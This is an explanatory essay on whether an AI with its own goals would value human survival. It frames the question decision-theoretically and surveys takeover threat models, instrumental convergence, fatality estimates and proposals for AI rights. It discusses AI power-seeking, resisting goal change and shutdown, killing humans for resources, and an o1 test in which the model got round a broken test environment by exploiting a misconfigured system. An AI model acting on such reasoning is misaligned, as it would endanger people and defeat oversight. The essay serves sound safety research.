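# Would an AI with its own goals value humanity's survival?

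## What it would take for an agent to value human survival

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have long asked whether an AI with its own goals would have any reason to keep humanity alive. They use decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, to state the question precisely. They turn to evolutionary biology for an account of how living creatures came to care about others of their kind. Because no such AI exists yet, they usually begin with an imagined case.

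Suppose an AI runs every power station, mine and chip factory on Earth through robots that it also builds and repairs. Eight billion people are still alive, and none of them can switch the AI off. Some do jobs for it, though its machines could learn those jobs. People occupy land and use electricity and water that the AI could put to other uses. The AI is comparing plans for the next century, and people survive in only some of them. What would have to be true of the AI, or of its situation, for it to choose one of those plans?

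Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls an AI population of this kind "self-sufficient". In a January 2026 post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined it as one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died, and said that present systems clearly can't do this. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI will reach that point. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. On either timetable, any reasons the AI has for sparing people would still need explaining.

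### Scores and choices

The standard way to make the question precise is to treat the AI as a value-maximising agent. Such an agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a numerical score for how well it meets the agent's goals, and it picks the action with the highest expected score.

The online reference entry *Utility function*, on Arbital, uses ice cream as its example. Suppose someone's utility function gives 8 to chocolate, 5 to vanilla and 0 to no ice cream. That person can have vanilla for certain, or take a gamble with a 70% chance of chocolate and a 30% chance of nothing. The gamble's expected score is the sum of each score times its probability: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6. This is more than 5, so the gamble is the better choice. If the chance of chocolate were only 50%, the expected score would be 4 and vanilla would be better.

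A walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella is a simple example of a value-maximising agent. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the chance of rain is 60%, and the walker gives 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry but encumbered, and 0 to being wet. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it at home has an expected score of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the scores were instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of preference would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker would leave it.

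An agent's choices depend on both the order of its preferences and how strong they are. An AI might prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, but that alone doesn't determine what it would do if keeping people meant giving up something else.

The value-maximising agent is an idealisation. Real people often choose in ways the theory fails to predict, and a real AI may too. The idealisation is still useful here because anything that affects such an agent's choice must appear in its scores or its probability estimates. Human survival can therefore make a difference to the agent only if it appears in at least one of these.

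### Two ways of mattering

An agent could value human survival for its own sake or only as a means to something else. The first is final value, also called intrinsic value, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. The second is instrumental value.

The textbook chapter *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example of wanting something for its own sake and an example of wanting something as a means. A person with a headache wants the pain to stop, usually for no further reason. A person who looks for a hammer to hang a picture wants the hammer because they want to see the picture on the wall and believe that this takes a hammer. They would stop wanting the hammer if they lost either that desire or that belief, for example if they found an adhesive strip on the back of the picture.

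An agent's instrumental values therefore change with its information, even while its final values stay fixed. The same chapter describes someone who wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it after hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again after hearing that there will be free beer. The person's basic desires need not have changed.

An agent can value something both for its own sake and for its usefulness. Someone may love a friend and also rely on that friend for lifts to work. If they buy a car, they no longer need the lifts, but the friendship survives if there was more to it than that. An AI could likewise value humanity in both ways. It could also value humanity only for its usefulness, and then it would stop valuing human survival once it no longer needed people.

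### An agent's own goals need not be selfish

In decision theory, saying that an AI "pursues only its own goals" means only that it acts on the goals it actually has, which may include the welfare of others. In *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, the slides for a game theory course, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain that a "self-interested" agent has its own view of which states of the world it likes and acts on that view, but need not care only about itself. A parent who would die to save a child is pursuing their own goal in this sense. David Hume went further and held that reason does not forbid a man to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease.

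An AI's goal could likewise have little to do with the AI itself. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines machines whose sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on an island, calculate the digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. Other AIs might want to prove theorems or want people to live well. Designers could build any of these AIs to place no final value on its own existence. Bostrom adds that such an agent would often still have an instrumental reason to stay in existence, because it could then keep serving its goal. This is an instance of what he calls instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different goals tend to have reason to use the same means. But once staying in existence stopped serving its goal, such an agent would have no reason left to do so.

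Nate Soares describes an unselfish AI in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy odd drives left over from its training. It also has itself taken apart, because keeping itself around to watch would not be the most efficient way to get more shows. Its lack of selfishness doesn't make it any safer. A thoroughly selfish AI, by contrast, might look after people very well for as long as it needed them to keep it running. How an agent would treat humanity therefore depends less on whether it is selfish than on whether and how people figure in its goals.

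### The comparison

Three quantities describe the AI's position, each in the agent's own units:

- V is the final value that it gives to human survival.
- S is the service that people do its other goals.
- K is what keeping people alive costs it.

S covers labour, knowledge and anything else that people provide, but only to the extent that the agent could not get it as easily without them. K covers land, energy, delays to the agent's projects, and precautions against people who might interfere. If the agent is uncertain about any of the three quantities, it uses the expected value, calculated as in the gamble on ice cream.

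Let G be the score that the agent expects from a plan with no people in it. A plan that is otherwise the same but keeps people alive scores G + V + S − K. The agent prefers the second plan when G + V + S − K is greater than G, which is to say when

V + S > K.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar comparison. Its estimate of whether people would survive an AI's industrial expansion depends largely on how strongly the AI is motivated to keep them alive, compared with what it would have to give up to do so.

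Some invented numbers show how the comparison behaves.

| Situation | V | S | K | V + S | Does the agent keep people alive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do some useful work | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 | No |
| Machines take over the work | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | No |
| The agent comes to value human survival for its own sake | 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 | Yes |

In the first row, people are useful, but their work is worth less to the agent than what it gives up to keep them. If K were 2, their work would be reason enough to keep them alive until machines could replace them. In the last row, people do nothing for the agent and it keeps them anyway. The margin is only 1, though, so the agent would stop keeping them if it found a use for the Earth's surface worth 2 more units. Final value does not depend on people's usefulness, but a large enough sacrifice can still outweigh it.

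When V is zero, the agent is indifferent to human survival, and its decision depends entirely on S and K. A hostile agent would have a negative V and would give something up to be rid of people. A V of zero describes how the agent ranks outcomes and has no bearing on what human lives are worth to the people who lead them.

Multiplying V, S and K by ten changes none of the agent's decisions, so the size of V is meaningful only relative to the same agent's S and K. A V of 6 in one AI cannot be compared with a V of 6 in another, for the same reason that decision theorists have no agreed way to compare Alice's utilities with Bob's.

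Each case below changes one of these three variables. For example, S is large for an AI that still needs human engineers, and a proposal to give AI something like parental feeling is meant to raise V.

### What would survive

"Humanity survives" can describe very different futures. People might go on governing themselves in a free and flourishing society. An AI might keep a small population in a place of its choosing, as a zoo keeps a rare animal. Or it might keep only records and genomes, from which someone could in principle study humans or bring them back.

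The fictional scenario AI 2027 has an ending of this last sort, in which humanity is gone but much of the information about it is preserved. The AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons once people get in the way of its factories, and its robots scan the victims' brains for later study or revival. By 2035, a memory bank holds genomes and brain scans. The AI has also bred human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does, and that are to people roughly what corgis are to wolves.

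Some living people could survive while many others die. According to an article in Scientific American, a nuclear war started by an AI would be a cataclysm, but it would probably leave some people alive who might rebuild the species. Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AIs (systems that act egregiously against their developers' intentions) took over, about half of the people now living would die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction would be around 25%. Even if everyone survived such a takeover, people would lose control of their future.

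V + S must be compared with K separately for each outcome, because the outcomes require different amounts of resources. Redwood Research estimates that an AI would need more resources to preserve the Earth's environment than to keep human bodies alive in shelters, and more for the shelters than to run digital copies of human minds. Suppose an AI wants to understand human biology and values this knowledge at 2. If an archive of genomes and scans takes resources worth 0.1 and holds everything the AI wants to know, it will make the archive. It would not have enough reason to keep a living population that takes resources worth 5 and would teach it nothing further. Likewise, an AI that needs a workforce has a reason to keep workers, but this reason does not extend to children, old people, or anyone's freedom. Only an agent that values people living well as an end in itself has a direct reason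 to want a flourishing society.

### What is likely and what is certain

Haggstrom, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, complains that critics take him to be saying that AI will wipe out humanity, when he says there is a serious risk that it will. He compares this to fire insurance, which people buy without believing that their house will burn down. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic, but in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another companion page to their book, they say that they don't mean the book's title as a claim of complete certainty. They compare it to a shout to a friend who is about to drink poison.

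Hopeful claims come in the same two strengths. The weaker claim is that a particular AI would probably spare people, given how its makers trained it and what it still needs from them. This might be true, but even near certainty about it would rest on facts about that AI and would not follow from its ability to reason. The much stronger claim is that reasoning alone would lead any agent able to think well enough to keep people alive, whatever its initial goals and situation.

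If V + S exceeds K, a value-maximising agent that knows this will, by definition, choose the plan with people over the same plan without them. This guarantee is limited because the definition doesn't establish whether V + S exceeds K for any particular AI, or whether it will continue to.

### A concern with a history

Haggstrom assumes, plausibly but without citing a survey, that nearly everyone would prefer humanity not to be wiped out. One exception is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), whom the companion pages to *If Anyone Builds It* quote asking whether it would be so bad if AIs replaced us. The common preference has an evolutionary history. Humans descend from animals that raised their young and lived in groups, and biologists have worked out conditions under which a tendency to help relatives spreads, the best known being Hamilton's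 rule. Bostrom remarks that even an alien, if it had evolved, might well have motives to do with food, injury and the protection of offspring, and that one from a social species might feel loyalty to its group and resent free-riders. An AI has no such ancestry, so it need not care about any of these things for their own sake. If it did come to care about people, that concern would have to come from something else, such as training on human writing or selection among competing AI systems, and there is no reason to assume in advance that the result would be the same as human concern.

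## A paperclip maximiser

If an AI has neither inherited concern for people nor acquired it in training, V is zero. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) credits the example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom later used goals like this to illustrate his orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A later section covers whether a very intelligent agent would reason its way out of such a goal. For now, we assume that the agent keeps its goal and pursues it very well.

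### Equal paperclips, equal scores

A paperclip maximiser scores a plan only by the number of paperclips the plan produces, and more paperclips always mean a higher score. If people survive under plan A and die under plan B, whichever plan produces more paperclips still scores higher.

If n(B) = n(A), then U(B) = f(n(B)) = f(n(A)) = U(A).

If n(B) = n(A) + 1, then U(B) = f(n(A) + 1) > f(n(A)) = U(A).

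The first line means that two plans with the same number of paperclips score the same, because f does not depend on what happens to people. This is what it means for V to be zero. The second line means that one extra paperclip decides which plan the agent picks. Suppose everyone lives under plan A and everyone dies under plan B. If one plan yields a trillion paperclips and the other yields a trillion and one, the agent picks the plan with the extra paperclip, whichever it is.

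People might still be useful to the agent, as the next section discusses, but suppose its machines can do everything people do at least as well and with no more resources, so that S is also zero. The agent then has a reason to choose the plan without people if K is even slightly above zero. K is a net figure, so if getting rid of people would use up more paperclips' worth of resources than it freed, K would be negative and the agent would leave them alone.

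### Why people would cost something

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that K would be above zero for an AI that is completely indifferent to humanity and to sentient life in general.

Soares first argues that living things are a source of energy, which is why animals eat them. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't redone the calculation for years. An AI could use that energy to expand sooner, letting its probes reach some galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. The rest of the solar system holds far more energy than life on Earth does, but Soares argues that an indifferent AI wouldn't have to choose between mining asteroids and using the biosphere. It would do both if the biosphere held more energy than it took to collect.

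People could also interfere. Having just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), they could build another that might rival the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them all well enough to catch every attempt, especially since they would try to avoid being caught.

Finally, people could die from what the AI does elsewhere. If it enclosed the Sun in energy collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze. In a comment under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says it is more likely, and more important, that the by-products of very fast industrial growth would ruin the climate. People can live only within narrow ranges of temperature, air and water. An agent that gave those ranges no weight would let its factories alter these conditions, and there is no reason to expect that people could survive the result.

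Christiano thinks all these losses to the AI would be small. He guesses that killing people would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. He accepts that a weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win a conflict, but thinks a very powerful one could contain them using almost no resources. Another commenter adds that even several AI guards for each person would not use much energy compared with people's own bodies. These are guesses about technology that doesn't exist, and they may well be nearer the truth than Soares's picture of people as valuable fuel. They make K smaller, but the guards and the month's delay are still losses, and an agent with V and S both at zero has nothing to offset them.

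### Indifference and hostility

A farmer who ploughs a field may destroy the nests of mice without disliking mice, and most likely without thinking about them. Yudkowsky, quoted by Soares, makes the same point about AI when he says that it neither hates nor loves people but can use their atoms for something else.

A hostile agent would behave differently from a paperclip maximiser in some situations. Suppose that a few thousand people escape to a distant shelter, where they threaten nobody and occupy nothing the agent wants. An agent with a V of −6 would give up as much as 6 units to hunt them down, while a paperclip maximiser would not put one paperclip's worth of effort into it. So people could in principle be safe from an indifferent agent by staying out of its way, but this would not protect them from a hostile one. It is hard to see how eight billion people could stay out of the way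 on a planet that the agent wanted for its industry, so the outcome for them would be much the same with either agent.

### A gap for sunlight

Some people who want faster AI development say that Earth is safe because the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for such a small part of it. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines asking an AI that has enclosed the Sun to leave a gap in the shell so that daylight still reaches Earth.

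The cost of the gap is easy to work out. Earth has a radius R of about 6.4 million metres and lies at a distance d of about 150 billion metres from the Sun. The share of sunlight that it intercepts is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77, which Arnault doesn't give to everyone who wants it.

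The AI could easily spare the resources to leave the gap, but it would make slightly fewer paperclips if it did. Being rich makes a gift relatively less expensive, but it isn't a reason to give one. People couldn't count on random generosity either. Arnault could make only about two billion gifts of $77 before his money ran out, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend $77 on.

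Yudkowsky uses the analogy only to rebut the claim that the size of the solar system would protect people from an AI that didn't care about them. It doesn't show that an AI would give people no weight. Arnault could spend $77 on a box of Lego if he wanted one, and Yudkowsky himself says that the wanting is almost all that matters. If the AI did care, the size of the solar system would make little difference, because keeping people alive takes little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need some 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that already falls on Earth. This is also why some critics think that very slight concern for people would be enough for humanity to survive, an argument discussed in its own section below.

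### Agents that want less

Yudkowsky's calculation assumes that the AI wants all the energy it can get. Bostrom gives an example of why a modest goal may not be safer. An agent wants exactly 32 paperclips and makes them. It can't be quite certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it uses more resources to check, and then to check again. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before. If no other action offers a higher expected score, the agent goes on checking and gathering resources for more checks.

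It matters a great deal here that V is exactly zero rather than very small. Suppose success scores 1, and the next round of checks would destroy humanity but raise the probability of success by one part in a trillion. An agent with a V of zero would carry on, while one with a V of two parts in a trillion would stop.

Yudkowsky also argues that companies have a commercial reason to build AIs that push hard, because such AIs solve more problems and so make more money. He points to a test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model was told to break into a computer program and find a secret text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. This is fair evidence that training on hard problems makes an AI persistent within a task,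 but much weaker evidence that the AI would go on acquiring resources after the task was finished.

### Instrumental convergence

Few real AIs will have goals involving paperclips, so the case matters more widely only if agents with other goals would do similar things. The argument that they would is called instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, arguing that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless someone took steps to counteract them. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, lists four: to become more efficient, to protect the goal from change, to acquire resources and to avoid shutdown.

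In his version, Bostrom lists five means that would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent might struggle to resist. For example, most people have good reason to file their tax returns, whatever else they want, but we wouldn't normally call this a drive.

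A paperclip maximiser could make more paperclips with more metal and energy. If someone changed its goal to making staples, it would make fewer paperclips in future, so the change would be bad by its present goal. An agent that calculated digits of pi would also need matter and energy, though for computers instead of wire. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to collect resources from far beyond it, to work out better uses for the planet and to defend it. He concludes that such agents would often have reason to remove threats and to acquire unlimited resources. People might be threats, and their bodies contain matter that such an agent could use.

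An agent can sometimes have a reason to change its goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions one that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to make deals with it. Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* and deny that rational agents must tend to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. One reader replies that developers will plausibly build AIs that use their current goals to judge the future, because people roughly do the same. A paperclip maximiser does this by definition. It values paperclips made at any time, including after a change of goal, so it has a reason to stop anyone from teaching it to care about people.

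### Useful to have, or worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's whole list. He starts by noting that the reasoning has a gap, because something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would probably help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take and he might fail anyway.

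Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. He treats her utility function as a random draw from all possible ones. If Sia has n options, he asks whether the probability that she chooses a particular one is greater than 1/n. This is a weak test, because an option can pass it even if Sia probably won't choose it.

Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her desires, and options that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each over the other. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, collecting resources or redesigning her own mind would delay her. Gallow concludes that the three biases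 at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

Gallow argues that saying a superintelligence could acquire resources at very little cost already assumes something about Sia's desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. This is a good objection to generalising from the paperclip maximiser to agents with unknown goals, but it doesn't affect the paperclip maximiser itself, whose goal is known and always requires more material.

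### Comparing power without knowing the goals

Tarsney tries to save part of the generalisation. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, where a result is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers everything that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival is an example, because a destroyed agent can get only what happens without it, which a surviving agent could usually also get by doing nothing. If an all-purpose resource such as money or energy widens the range in every direction, almost any agent will want it and accept some risk to get it.

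Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in such cases there may be no way to say which position a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards, and this example uses ten. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, which leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is easy to please gives a score of 1 to nine of the outcomes and 0 to the tenth, while one that is hard to please gives 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. Their best expected scores in each position are as follows.

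| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The first agent mainly wants protection from the one outcome it dislikes, while the second wants a better chance of the one it likes. Until we know which kind of agent an AI is, we can't predict this choice from the claim that it will seek power.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with that much power could almost certainly bring about whatever outcome it liked best, so almost any agent would find such power attractive. It might still hold back if its prospects were already very good or if the attempt meant giving up a great deal. The argument also supports much weaker predictions in a world with many competing powers, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power. Gallow's objection is therefore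 weakest against an AI like the one imagined at the start of this report, which already runs every mine and power station on Earth.

Even absolute power need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings for everybody. Each has complete power over the pizza without having taken any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want incompatible things and won't give way, as would humans and an AI that wants to turn the Earth into paperclips.

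### How far an agent would go

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help many agents achieve their goals and asks what they would sacrifice for it. He distinguishes this claim from the claim that many agents would therefore pursue power, and from the much stronger claim that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without trying to obliterate every competitor.

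In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a paper about whether people could switch off a dangerous AI, Thorstad identifies the missing premise. An agent may have several final goals, and serving one may damage the others. A catastrophe for humanity would seriously set back many of the goals an AI might have. The argument therefore has to assume either that the AI gives no final value to things like human welfare or that its other goals can outweigh them. In the terms used here, with S at zero, V must be zero or at any rate less than K.

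Mathematical results have not supplied this premise. In the best-known one, published in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between states carrying rewards, where shutdown is a state it can never leave. They considered different ways of swapping the rewards among the states and proved that at least as many of these favour keeping options open as favour shutdown. In reply, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that going there tends to be the best choice. If the theorem is a guide to what real agents will do, designers could make them harmless by enlarging Dreamland, and if it isn't, it gives no reason to expect them to resist shutdown.

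Thorstad argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so the values it would have after a reshuffle don't affect what it does. For example, someone who sees an old lady who needs help crossing the street could rob, blackmail or murder her. There are more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

Defenders of the original argument can concede much of this. Soares says in the discussion under his post that the case for expecting AI to kill everyone depends not only on indifference but also on the claim that AI is unlikely to care about people. He doesn't argue for that claim in the post, but he believes it because he thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. Thorstad shows that the premise needs more support than it has received,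 but he doesn't show that V would be large enough to protect people. Tarsney also remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry.

### The two conditions

The paperclip maximiser shows that an AI could kill everyone without bearing people any ill will, even if keeping them alive would take few resources. The thought experiment assumes that the AI places no value on humanity's survival and has enough power to act accordingly, so it can't be evidence for either assumption.

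Gaining power can change how an agent behaves even if its goal stays the same. Suppose a paperclip maximiser in an ordinary factory expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps working with people. If it attacks them, it has a 1% chance of taking over and making 50,000, and a 99% chance that people dismantle it before it makes any. The expected yield of an attack is 500 paperclips, so it keeps working. If its chance of success rises to 10%, the expected yield becomes 5,000 and it attacks. Bostrom describes the same switch in an agent that calculates digits of pi. It would cooperate only until it expected to calculate more digits by destroying the human species. Whether any AI reaches that position depends on how capable AIs become, how many of them there are and what people do to restrain them.

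V is zero in this story because the storyteller chose a goal that doesn't include people. An AI from a real developer might give people some weight. It also might not have a single overriding goal. Heylighen objects in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that scenarios of this kind treat an intelligent agent as a single-goal optimiser, which evolved agents are not. Finding V for an AI that someone has actually trained would require studying that AI and its training.

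## An AI that could still gain something from people

If everyone on Earth died tomorrow, a paperclip maximiser would soon be in trouble, because people run its power stations, make its chips and replace the parts that fail. V is still zero, but S is very large, because almost every paperclip the AI expects to make depends on human help. It is less clear whether S could stay above K as the AI grew more capable. People who hope so usually argue that the AI would need human labour, gain from trading with people, learn from them, or worry that someone might be watching it.

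### Labour and maintenance

The online essay *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* applies the idea of convergent means to an AI whose only final goal is to learn and grow. This AI needs electricity and electronic components, which people supply, so if it wants to survive, it has reason to want people to survive too. The essay concludes that the AI would step in to prevent nuclear war and dangerous virus research, much as farmers look after their herds. It would do this without caring about anyone, and it might override privacy laws in the process.

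This is right about an AI that can't manage alone. Suppose an AI will make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips over the next century if people live. If it kills them, it can use their resources too and make 1,100 tonnes, but only if its machines can mine, build and repair without help. If they can't, it makes almost nothing. An AI that is 50% sure of its machines expects 550 tonnes from killing everyone, so it leaves people alone. Once it is 91% sure, it expects 1,001 tonnes, so killing everyone becomes the better option, though it might wait if another year of testing would make it surer.

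The agent also has a reason to end its dependence on people quickly, because anyone who can cut off its electricity can stop it making paperclips. When Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI will be self-sufficient, they are in effect disagreeing about how long that dependence will protect humanity.

Even then, an AI might keep people on as helpers if they improved its work. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that a person and a chess program together play better than a person alone but worse than the program alone. Doctors working with an AI often diagnose patients less well than the AI does alone. A superintelligence that wanted varied opinions could design many AI minds, which could differ from one another more than people do and use less energy.

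Chess and diagnosis are narrow tasks, and neither involves physical work such as fixing a pump. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, observe that people are still far better than machines at most jobs that involve handling awkward objects, such as folding laundry. They don't expect this general advantage to last long, but they think people could stay ahead for some time at an odd assortment of jobs, because nobody can predict which ones will be difficult for AI. A later section considers whether natural selection could favour AIs that help the people who restart failed systems.

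Being useful doesn't guarantee good treatment. One commenter under *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* takes up the comparison with farming and describes farmers deliberately starving hens near the end of the hens' lives to get more eggs. An AI that needed people for repairs might breed them to be clever enough to mend it but not to fight it. The commenter also thinks that free people would threaten any AI that kept them, and that their skill at repairs might not outweigh the danger. In the terms used here, people's freedom adds to K, and the AI could reduce K by taking that freedom away.

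### What trade can do

People might still have something to sell even if machines became better than them at everything. The argument relies on comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage at a job if they give up less by doing it than others would.

Salib and Goldstein explain this with the example of a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour, and an accountant, Betty, who charges $300 to prepare Alice's tax return. The job takes Betty an hour. Alice could do it in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower.

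They then imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. Some invented figures show why it might hire people. In an hour, the AI's chips can either find 100 new primes or steer the robots that service one rack of servers, so servicing the rack itself means giving up 100 primes. A person offers to do the job in return for a vaccine formula, which the AI can work out in twelve minutes, giving up 20 primes. If it accepts, the AI ends up with 80 more primes than if it had used its robots, even if the person takes all day.

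If the AI becomes ten times faster at everything, steering the robots takes only six minutes, but it could find 100 primes in that time, so servicing the rack still means giving up 100 primes. The AI's progress therefore doesn't remove the gain from trade if it improves evenly. Salib and Goldstein say that trade generally becomes more valuable as the AI becomes more powerful. For any one job, such as servicing racks, this is true only if the AI improves faster at finding primes than at that job. If its robots improve faster, the gain shrinks and may disappear.

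### When taking pays more than trading

So far the AI has had two options, to trade with people or to leave them alone, but a powerful AI could also take what they have. Suppose the land and energy that keep one person alive yield 2 units for the AI through that person's work (S = 2) and 50 units if the AI uses them directly (K = 50). Leaving the person alone yields nothing, trade yields 2, and seizure yields 50. The theory of comparative advantage correctly ranks trade above leaving people alone, but it assumes that people keep their property if they refuse a deal.

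Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit. They argue that the AI will keep trading only if its scarcest resource is one that human workers don't use up. Workers don't consume computer chips, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people and paying them in energy or medicine. But people need energy to live, so an AI short of energy would do its own maintenance, which by assumption it does more efficiently, and would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

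They add that a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which it could again be short of chips. This is possible, but an AI that can build fusion reactors can presumably build chip factories too. Those factories need land and materials, some of which people occupy or use, so it is hard to see why the AI would keep running short of things that people don't need.

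However, the AI would lose some units to fighting and damage if it seized the 50. If it would lose more than 48, it would do better to trade.

### Rights for AIs as a route to peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs certain legal rights to make peace more attractive to both AIs and people. They start from a game in which people and an AI with different goals each choose whether to attack the other. The payoffs below are illustrative.

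| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If people hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000, and if they attack, it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. People face the same payoffs. So both sides attack and get 1,000, though they would each get 3,000 if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

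Salib and Goldstein think present law pushes people and advanced AIs into this position. A company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. If the AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. Threatening the AI with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects deletion. A law against switching it off might not reassure it either, because people would give something up each day by obeying the law, and they could later repeal it. If people expected the AI to grow stronger, they would also have a reason to strike first.

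Salib and Goldstein favour giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over damage. These rights would support ordinary deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. They would not make a peace treaty enforceable, because if an AI broke a promise not to destroy humanity, no court would be left to hear the case. In the model, each ordinary deal earns each side 3 units, and an attack ends all future deals. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001 units, which is more than it could have won by attacking.

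The model leaves out the chance that trade ends for some other reason, for example because the AI no longer needs what people sell. If each deal has a probability q of being the last, the expected number of deals is 1/q and the expected total is 3/q. That total exceeds 5,000 only if q is below 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,667. Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, which they say would generally just raise the number of deals needed. But if an agent discounts each deal by more than 0.06% relative to the one before, no number of deals will add up to 5,000.

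Each side must also trust the other. Suppose peaceful trade is worth X to the AI in total, and it thinks people will keep the peace with probability p. It then expects pX from trading and 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p) from attacking. If X is 10,000, the AI should trade as long as p is above 1/6. If X is only 5,001, p must be above 99.9%. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains possible even with rights in place, but suggest that granting those rights would help show that people meant to cooperate.

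They also point to evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is reasonable evidence about people, but neither side in these cases could easily wipe out the other and replace its workers with machines.

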